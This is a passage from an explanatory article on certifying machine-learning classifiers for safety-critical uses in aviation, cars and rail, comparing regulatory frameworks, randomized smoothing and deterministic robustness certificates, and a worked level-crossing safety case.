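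In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation with little or no human involvement. Evidence of robustness would presumably have to be stronger at Level 3, because people would have little or no chance to catch a wrong output.

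The conference paper also suggests questions that other authorities might ask applicants, including how the developer verified that the model meets "generalisation and robustness properties" and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA doesn't say whether developers should answer with a proof, a sample or a set of tests.

EASA is more specific about software tools. An AI-based tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but a tool whose output goes unchecked should meet requirements that match the risk. The same principle makes sense for smoothing certifiers and solvers, though they are not necessarily AI-based tools. An independent proof checker, or an assessor who redraws the noise, would reduce the need to examine the original program.

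EASA also expected to draw on an industry standard that the SAE International G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 committees are writing together. The Concept Paper described it in 2024 as still in development, and EASA's conference paper does not mention it. Until the standard is published, aviation has no agreed industry process for machine learning comparable to DO-178C for conventional software.

The FAA is at an earlier stage than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing policy, and an applicant can't use it to show compliance. The FAA distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and it intends to start with low-risk uses to gain experience. EASA makes a similar distinction and does not yet accept systems that learn in service. In 2026, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*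 (Military & Aerospace Electronics) still described both agencies as developing guidance. Neither agency's published plans specify an acceptable certification error.

### Cars and the EU AI Act

ISO published its first specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024. It extends the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. A developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from the needs of the whole vehicle, manages the training data, tests the result and combines the evidence in an assurance argument, which is similar to a safety case. The developer chooses the metrics and targets and must justify the choice. Either a sampled or a deterministic certificate could be part of the argument.

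The EU AI Act goes a little further. Article 9(8) requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The word "probabilistic" shows that the legislators expected evidence about rates and likelihoods and did not insist on proof. But the Act gives no numbers, and a threshold for acceptable error does not limit the chance that the evidence is wrong. A developer could set a threshold of 99 percent certified accuracy and meet it with certificates at any failure probability α.

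Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. This gives worst-case certificates, whether deterministic or high-probability, a clearer purpose than they have under EASA's objectives. But the Act doesn't mention certificates or specify what size of adversarial change developers should consider.

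These articles do not apply directly to aircraft and cars. The Act as adopted in 2024 leaves both to their own sector rules, which must take the high-risk requirements into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. The duties are not yet in force for the systems that the Act regulates directly. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

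The European standards meant to fill in the Act's details were also late. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues wrote in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (September 2025) that there was still no detailed scheme for assessing whether a system conforms to the Act.

### Letting an authority choose the number

Levy and Perl think regulators should fill this gap themselves. They argue that neither Article 9 nor Article 15 specifies what form the evidence must take, and that no major framework defines acceptable risk in numbers. That is largely right, although they do not discuss the "probabilistic thresholds" of Article 9(8). They propose a procedure in two stages:

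1. A public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, that the system must withstand. (These symbols have different meanings in EASA's bounds.) Both numbers are public and come before any testing.
2. The developer, or an independent assessor, runs RoMA and gRoMA, the sampling tools that estimate failures by fitting a normal curve to confidence scores. The system gets its certificate only if the upper bound on its failure probability is no higher than δ.

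The argument for the first stage is that choosing an acceptable failure rate requires a value judgement, which a technical method can't make. Levy and Perl compare it to setting a speed limit, where a society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. In their view, developers now make such judgements privately when they choose a training objective or deployment threshold. The same complaint applies to EASA's LM-02, which leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant, although EASA can refuse a level it finds too lenient.

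The second-stage tools, like smoothing, need only the network's outputs, so an assessor could repeat the test and check the certificate even if a commercial supplier refused to share the weights. After a software update, the assessor would run the test again with the same δ and ε.

### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images for automatic emergency braking. They set δ at the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. The regulator divides this allowance among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, using the exposure weights described earlier. The developer takes images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, disturbs them, estimates how often detection fails, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

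Levy and Perl's case study reports no failure probability, sample size or certificate for any braking network, and describes only what would happen if the bound were below 10⁻⁹. They call it a structured proof of concept and leave a test on a real deployed system to future work. They also write that it validates the method's statistical properties under realistic industrial conditions, but it cannot do that without results.

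The required sample size alone would probably prevent a certificate. Levy and Perl say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ needs at 99 percent confidence. For scores between 0 and 1, the formula is ln(100)/(2 × (10⁻⁹)²), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Even at one pass per image and 1.1 milliseconds per pass, that would take one graphics card about 80 million years. Plain counting needs 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which is already difficult. Hoeffding's inequality needs far more samples because it doesn't account for how rare the failures are. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is "notoriously conservative" and might lead developers to abandon networks that are safe enough.

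The units don't match either. The limit of 10⁻⁹ is per hour, but the sampling estimates a probability per disturbed image. If the camera takes ten decisions a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per image allows up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ expected failures per hour, which is 36,000 times the limit. The exposure weights could correct for this if they counted images per hour, but in the example the weight for electronic noise is 1 because the noise is always present.

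Another gap is that the test starts only from images the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses one pedestrian in 100 on clean images, those images never enter the sample, and it could still pass. The certificate would then give the chance that a disturbance spoils a correct detection, which a reader might easily mistake for the chance of missing a pedestrian.

Levy and Perl list several limits of their scheme. Industry has not yet adopted RoMA and gRoMA, and they lack the decades of testing that DO-178 has had. The regulator may choose a range of disturbances that misses the real hazards. They also accept that sampling may overlook a narrow region of failures, as in the earlier example, and that the certificate doesn't apply outside the chosen range. Like RoMA's scores, the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which is awkward for a scheme meant to supply evidence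 under Article 15.

Their advice to redefine the disturbances until the scores follow a normal curve also undermines the first stage, in which the authority was supposed to fix the range before testing. When applicants choose methods for checking whether data are representative, EASA advises them to settle their requirements first, so that they don't justify a method after seeing its results. Applied to the disturbance range, the same advice would rule out narrowing it after testing.

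But the first stage doesn't depend on these tools. An authority could set the failure probability and the disturbances, then accept a plain count of failures or, for a small controller, the proven interval from Li and colleagues' box-splitting method. For deliberate attacks, it could set a radius, a certification error and the share of test images that must have a certificate. Nobody has officially proposed such numbers yet.

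### An auditor's test on fresh data

TÜV Austria, a private testing and certification company, has developed an audit catalogue for machine learning since 2019 with researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Schweighofer and colleagues describe its central requirements. The developer must statistically define the domain in which the system will operate, and the system must reach minimum performance levels that depend on the risk. A statistical test checks those levels on independent samples from that domain. Auditors have already used the criteria on systems in production.

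To show with 95 percent confidence that a system is right at least 99 percent of the time, an auditor needs 299 independent cases without a mistake, or 2,995 if the target is 99.9 percent. At that confidence level, which the IEC 61508 annex also uses, the auditor has a 5 percent chance of passing a system that falls just short of the target.

In one respect, this test is more informative for a braking system than Levy and Perl's, because a random sample of real scenes includes those the network gets wrong without any disturbance, along with natural glare and dirt at roughly their true frequency. But the sample must be independent. In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues found data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training. This could happen if a developer put neighbouring frames of one video into both sets. They also found badly defined domains, neglected biases,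 and systems with no check for gradual changes in the incoming data.

Passing this audit does not give a system legal approval, and the statistical test covers only inputs drawn at random from the application domain. A system that makes no mistakes on 2,995 sampled scenes may still fail on every scene that an attacker has altered.

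## What must a safety argument show besides the certificate?

A robustness certificate rules out one cause of error, a small change to the input that alters the classifier's answer. A safety case has to limit every way in which a system could act on a wrong answer. For a classifier with smoothing certificates, there are five:

- An unlucky draw of noise produces a false certificate, or a run-time vote that differs from the ideal classifier's answer.
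- Someone or something changes the input by more than the certified radius.
- The certifier abstains, and the system acts on the answer anyway.
- The answer is stable but wrong, because the classifier gives the same wrong label to the original input.
- A fault in the software, the noise generator or the hardware invalidates the result.

These five events cover every way the system can act on a wrong answer. If the system acts on a wrong answer whose certificate is true, and the change to the input is within the radius, then the original input must have received the same wrong answer. By the union bound, the probability of acting on a wrong answer is at most the sum of the five events' probabilities. The certification error α limits only the sampling error, which a developer can make negligible by running the model on more noisy copies of the input.

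### How large the parts are

Zargarbashi and colleagues ran ordinary smoothing on 2,048 ImageNet photographs as a baseline for their proxy certificates. They used ResNet-50, a common mid-sized image network, with σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. At a radius of 0.14, the images divide as follows.

| Outcome | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Certified and correct | 56.08% |
| Certified and wrong | 13.98% |
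| Not certified | 29.94% |

About 44 percent of the images had no certified correct answer. Sampling error would make at most two of the 2,048 certificates invalid on average, while about 286 images were certified with a wrong label.

These figures are shares of test images, not of accidents, and a detector that only has to tell "vehicle" from "no vehicle" should do far better. But its stable errors would have to fall more than a hundredfold before an α of 0.001 mattered as much as those errors.

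A high certification rate can also hide these errors. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a larger vision transformer behind a denoising step, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. At a radius of 0.25, it certified 78.96 percent of images, compared with 64.91 percent for ResNet-50. The share both certified and correct rose only from 53.61 to 55.23 percent, so most of the increase in certificates came from wrong answers. A safety case should therefore report correct and wrong certified answers separately.

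Requiring a larger radius filters out some of the errors. With ResNet-50, 20 percent of the certificates were for wrong labels at a radius of 0.14, compared with 10 percent at 0.75. But the larger radius also reduced certified accuracy from 56.08 to 41.12 percent.

### What insisting on determinism costs

For comparison, Zargarbashi and colleagues quote a deterministic method, a Lipschitz network from 2023, that certified the correct label for 35.0 percent of ImageNet images at the same radius. The largest of the newer networks by Hu and colleagues reaches 41.2 percent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that choosing a deterministic method would lower certified accuracy by 15 to 21 percentage points to remove an error of at most 0.1 points.

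The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ in architecture and training, and Zargarbashi and colleagues copied the deterministic figures from the original papers. With only 2,048 images, the smoothing figure is uncertain by about two points either way. It may also understate what smoothing can do, because a σ of 0.5 is more noise than a radius of 0.14 needs. However, smoothing needed 2,000 passes per image, which is too slow for live video, while the Lipschitz networks needed one.

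A stricter α would not close the gap, because a certifier can offset it by using more copies. At a radius of 0.14 and an α of 0.001, a certifier with 1,950 copies needs an observed vote share of about 64 percent. With 100,000 copies, 63 percent is enough even at an α of 2⁻¹²⁸.

The system must still handle images that a deterministic method fails to certify. If it stops and asks for help, the lost coverage means more interruptions. If it acts anyway, it has no guarantee on those images, and requiring a deterministic method has made it less safe.

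### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, which need not be an adversarial example. An attacker can push an image so far into the region of a wrong label that the altered image is certified too. Their extreme example is a classifier that returns the same label for everything with a vote share of 0.75, so that every input gets a certificate but the certificates are useless.

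If an attacker moved a received image by no more than its certified radius, the certificate implies that the original would have received the same answer. But an operator can't tell from the image how far the attacker moved it. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal a certifier gives an operator is the absence of a certificate. Altered images may tend to have smaller radii, but the researchers call this a heuristic with no theory behind it.

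A safety argument must also justify its choice of distance. Within an L2 radius of 0.14, an attacker can change about 1,300 of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image by one brightness level each. Changing all of them by one level gives an L2 distance of 1.52, almost eleven times the radius. An attacker who limits the largest change to any one value, instead of the L2 distance, can therefore leave the certified ball with a change nobody would see.

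Their other concerns are more practical:

- Published radii can help an attacker, because they show where adversarial examples cannot be.
- A radius of 2 means little by itself. In one dataset it might enclose every other image, and in another none.
- Researchers test on a few standard image collections and rarely compare the computing needs of different methods. VNN-COMP, the verification contest, leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods.
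- Most certification code is research code. Cullen and colleagues recommend the example of OpenDP, an open project for differential privacy (a method of protecting individuals in published statistics), whose contributors check both proofs and code.
- People who hear "guaranteed" may neglect other protections, which would make certificates "security theater".

All of these apply to deterministic certificates too. None of the six open questions that Cullen and colleagues pose concerns the certification error. The main difference between the two kinds is that bound propagation needs a lot of memory and limits the choice of network, while smoothing needs many passes through the network.

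Keeping radii secret gives limited protection. An attacker who sees a Lipschitz network's scores can calculate the radius, and one who can query the base classifier can estimate the votes. Secrecy mainly hinders an attacker who sees only the final label.

Cullen and colleagues also consider two replies from defenders of certificates. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this, but think the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other measures. The second is that certificates are tools for specialists, who know their limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that managers and customers will read the claims too.

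The first reply is convincing when a safety case states the distance, the radius and the share of inputs certified, and keeps its other protections. Cullen and colleagues warn of complacency largely by analogy with privacy guarantees that came to be used as advertising. They don't describe a deployed system whose operators relaxed because of a certificate. But their warning about wording is fair and takes little effort to follow.

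### Collision avoidance: a network with an answer key

For some small networks, a developer can check every answer. ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-avoidance system in today's airliners, looks up its advice in a table that lists a score for every possible instruction, such as "turn left", at each combination of positions and speeds. The system issues the instruction with the highest score. The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer may have half a gigabyte. Researchers have therefore trained small networks to reproduce the tables.

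Reluplex, an early solver for neural networks, proved ten properties of prototype ACAS Xu networks. But the proofs did not show that the networks agree everywhere with the lookup table they were trained to approximate.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, achieve full agreement in a simpler way. They run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct advice for each entry that the network gets wrong. In operation, the system checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if the current situation is not on it. A poor network makes the list longer but does not make the combined system less accurate.

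They built one such system for horizontal advice and one for vertical, using open-source simplifications of ACAS X.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's demand for a generalisation bound with certainty instead of probability, because the gap between development and operation is zero. That holds only at the table's grid points. The horizontal system has entries for 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds before closest approach, so an aircraft with 50 seconds left gets the advice for 40 or 60. The original tables interpolate between entries, and Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee between grid points to future work. An earlier Safety Net, by Damour and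 colleagues in 2021, covered continuous regions by using solvers on 304,000 boxes, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach.

The simplified system also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries per network. Checking them all would still be practical, taking about seven hours per network at the 20 microseconds per entry they measured, though larger networks would run more slowly. The list of exceptions might be harder to fit into an aircraft's memory.

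### What nobody can check in a camera network

A camera network has no such table. There are about 10³⁶²,⁵⁰⁷ possible 224×224 colour images, and nobody has a list of their correct labels. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* concludes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they have no mathematical definition. For example, a solver can use the condition "the range is below 500 feet" but not "there is a pedestrian".

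Network size alone is no longer the obstacle, at least for proofs of stability. Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger brought little improvement. Hu and colleagues reached two billion with a network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. They build it from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect data without stretching it, so the bound on the whole network stays tight. Their training method moves from one orthogonal matrix to another, which avoids the heavy computation needed to make ordinary matrices orthogonal.

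They also had to replace convolution, the usual way of combining neighbouring parts of an image. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it simply shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. Their network therefore shifts some features one position sideways, up or down, and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them.

The method works only for networks designed this way. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no straightforward Lipschitz limit, so a developer cannot take an existing vision transformer and certify it with this method. Hu and colleagues also train with approximations that leave the matrices slightly off orthogonal, and they correct this once per pass through the training data. An assessor should check the final matrices, which is easy because an orthogonal matrix times its transpose is the identity matrix.

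A developer can prove deterministically that a large, purpose-built camera network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of the original, but cannot prove that the answer is right. The evidence for that has to come from labelled examples, and any conclusion from a sample has some chance of being wrong. A safety case for a camera therefore contains a statistical step even if every robustness certificate in it is deterministic.

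### A safety case for a level crossing

Suppose a camera watches a railway level crossing. After the barriers close, the system has several seconds to decide whether the track is clear, and the signal lets the train through only if it is. A radar watches the same area. The numbers below are invented to show how the parts combine.

The main claim is that the signal shows "clear" with a vehicle on the track at most once in 100 million closures. For 1,000 crossings with 100 trains a day each, that would be about one event every three years. The system works as follows:

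1. It checks that the weather, light and camera readings resemble conditions in which the developer tested it.
2. It classifies 1,000 noisy copies of the picture, with σ at 0.5 and α at 10⁻⁹. It accepts "clear" only with a certified radius of at least 0.5, which takes about 91 percent of the votes.
3. It asks the radar, which must also report a clear track.
4. If any check fails, the signal stays red and a signaller looks at the crossing.

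At the 1.1 milliseconds per pass that Cohen and colleagues measured, the 1,000 copies take about a second.

Suppose a vehicle is on the track in one closure in 10,000, the camera certifies "clear" in 1% of those cases, and the radar misses one vehicle in 1,000. If the camera and radar fail independently, the chance of a dangerous signal is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per closure, a tenth of the limit. With an α of 10⁻⁹, sampling error could add at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁶. With an α of 0.001, it could add at most 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the contribution from stable wrong answers.

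| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions are ones the developer tested | Comparison with recorded conditions | A condition that no sensor measures, such as a cobweb on the lens |
| No change up to 0.5 altered the answer | The certificate, with fresh noise for each picture | A larger change, or a fault in the noise or the code |
| The camera rarely certifies "clear" with a vehicle present | 299 test scenes with a vehicle, none certified "clear" | Test scenes unlike real ones, or test pictures that leaked into training |
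| A red signal is safe | Railway procedures | Signallers who see many false alarms and stop looking carefully |
| The radar catches what the camera misses | Joint tests of both | A shared weakness, such as heavy snow or a low, flat trailer |

For the first step, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that a developer can build from recorded data. Each recorded condition becomes the centre of a bell-shaped bump. The program combines the bumps into a score between 0 and 1 and accepts a new condition if its score is above a threshold. If a condition known to be unsuitable scores too high, the program narrows the bumps responsible. The check is deterministic, since the same data always give the same boundary, whatever their order. But it also has a statistical part, because the threshold comes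 from a sample of acceptable conditions and a chosen limit on how many of them the check may wrongly reject.

The assumption that the camera and radar fail independently is the weakest part of the calculation. If the radar also misses one in 50 of the vehicles that the camera misses, the chance of a dangerous signal rises to 2 × 10⁻⁸, twice the limit. Testing the two together is safer. Since a vehicle is present in one closure in 10,000, the claim holds if both sensors miss the same vehicle at most once in 10,000 times. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 scenes in which a vehicle is present and at least one sensor detects it, which is a lot of work but feasible with staged scenes. The evidence then has a 5 percent chance of misleading the developer, 50 times the usual α.

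An attacker changes the calculation more than α does. Someone who can alter the video feed by more than 0.5 could make the camera miss every vehicle, and the chance of a dangerous signal would rise to 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, ten times the limit. The developer should protect the feed with digital signatures, which detect changes of any size. The certificate is still useful against small changes that a signature can't catch, such as interference in the camera before the picture is signed.

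A safety argument must also show that the system abstains rarely enough to be usable. If it abstained as often as ResNet-50 did on ImageNet, signallers would have to check about 30 of the 100 trains a day at each crossing, and they would soon start to approve trains by habit. Telling a vehicle from an empty track is much easier than classifying ImageNet images, so the abstention rate should be lower, but the developer has to measure it. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop raised a similar concern, that planning for exaggerated worst cases can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. A deterministic certifier with lower coverage would add to the signallers' work, and its speed would bring little benefit at a crossing that has seconds to spare.

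The workshop participants also pointed out that run-time monitoring is harder because nobody knows the right answer at the time. At a level crossing, the answer often comes soon afterwards, because the signaller finds out which sensor was right whenever the camera certifies "clear" and the radar reports a vehicle. At the assumed rates, 1,000 crossings would have about 3,650 closures a year with a vehicle on the track, and the camera would miss about 36 of them. If the records showed 100 misses in a year, the assumed miss rate would almost certainly be wrong, and the operator would have to withdraw the claim until the developer found the cause.
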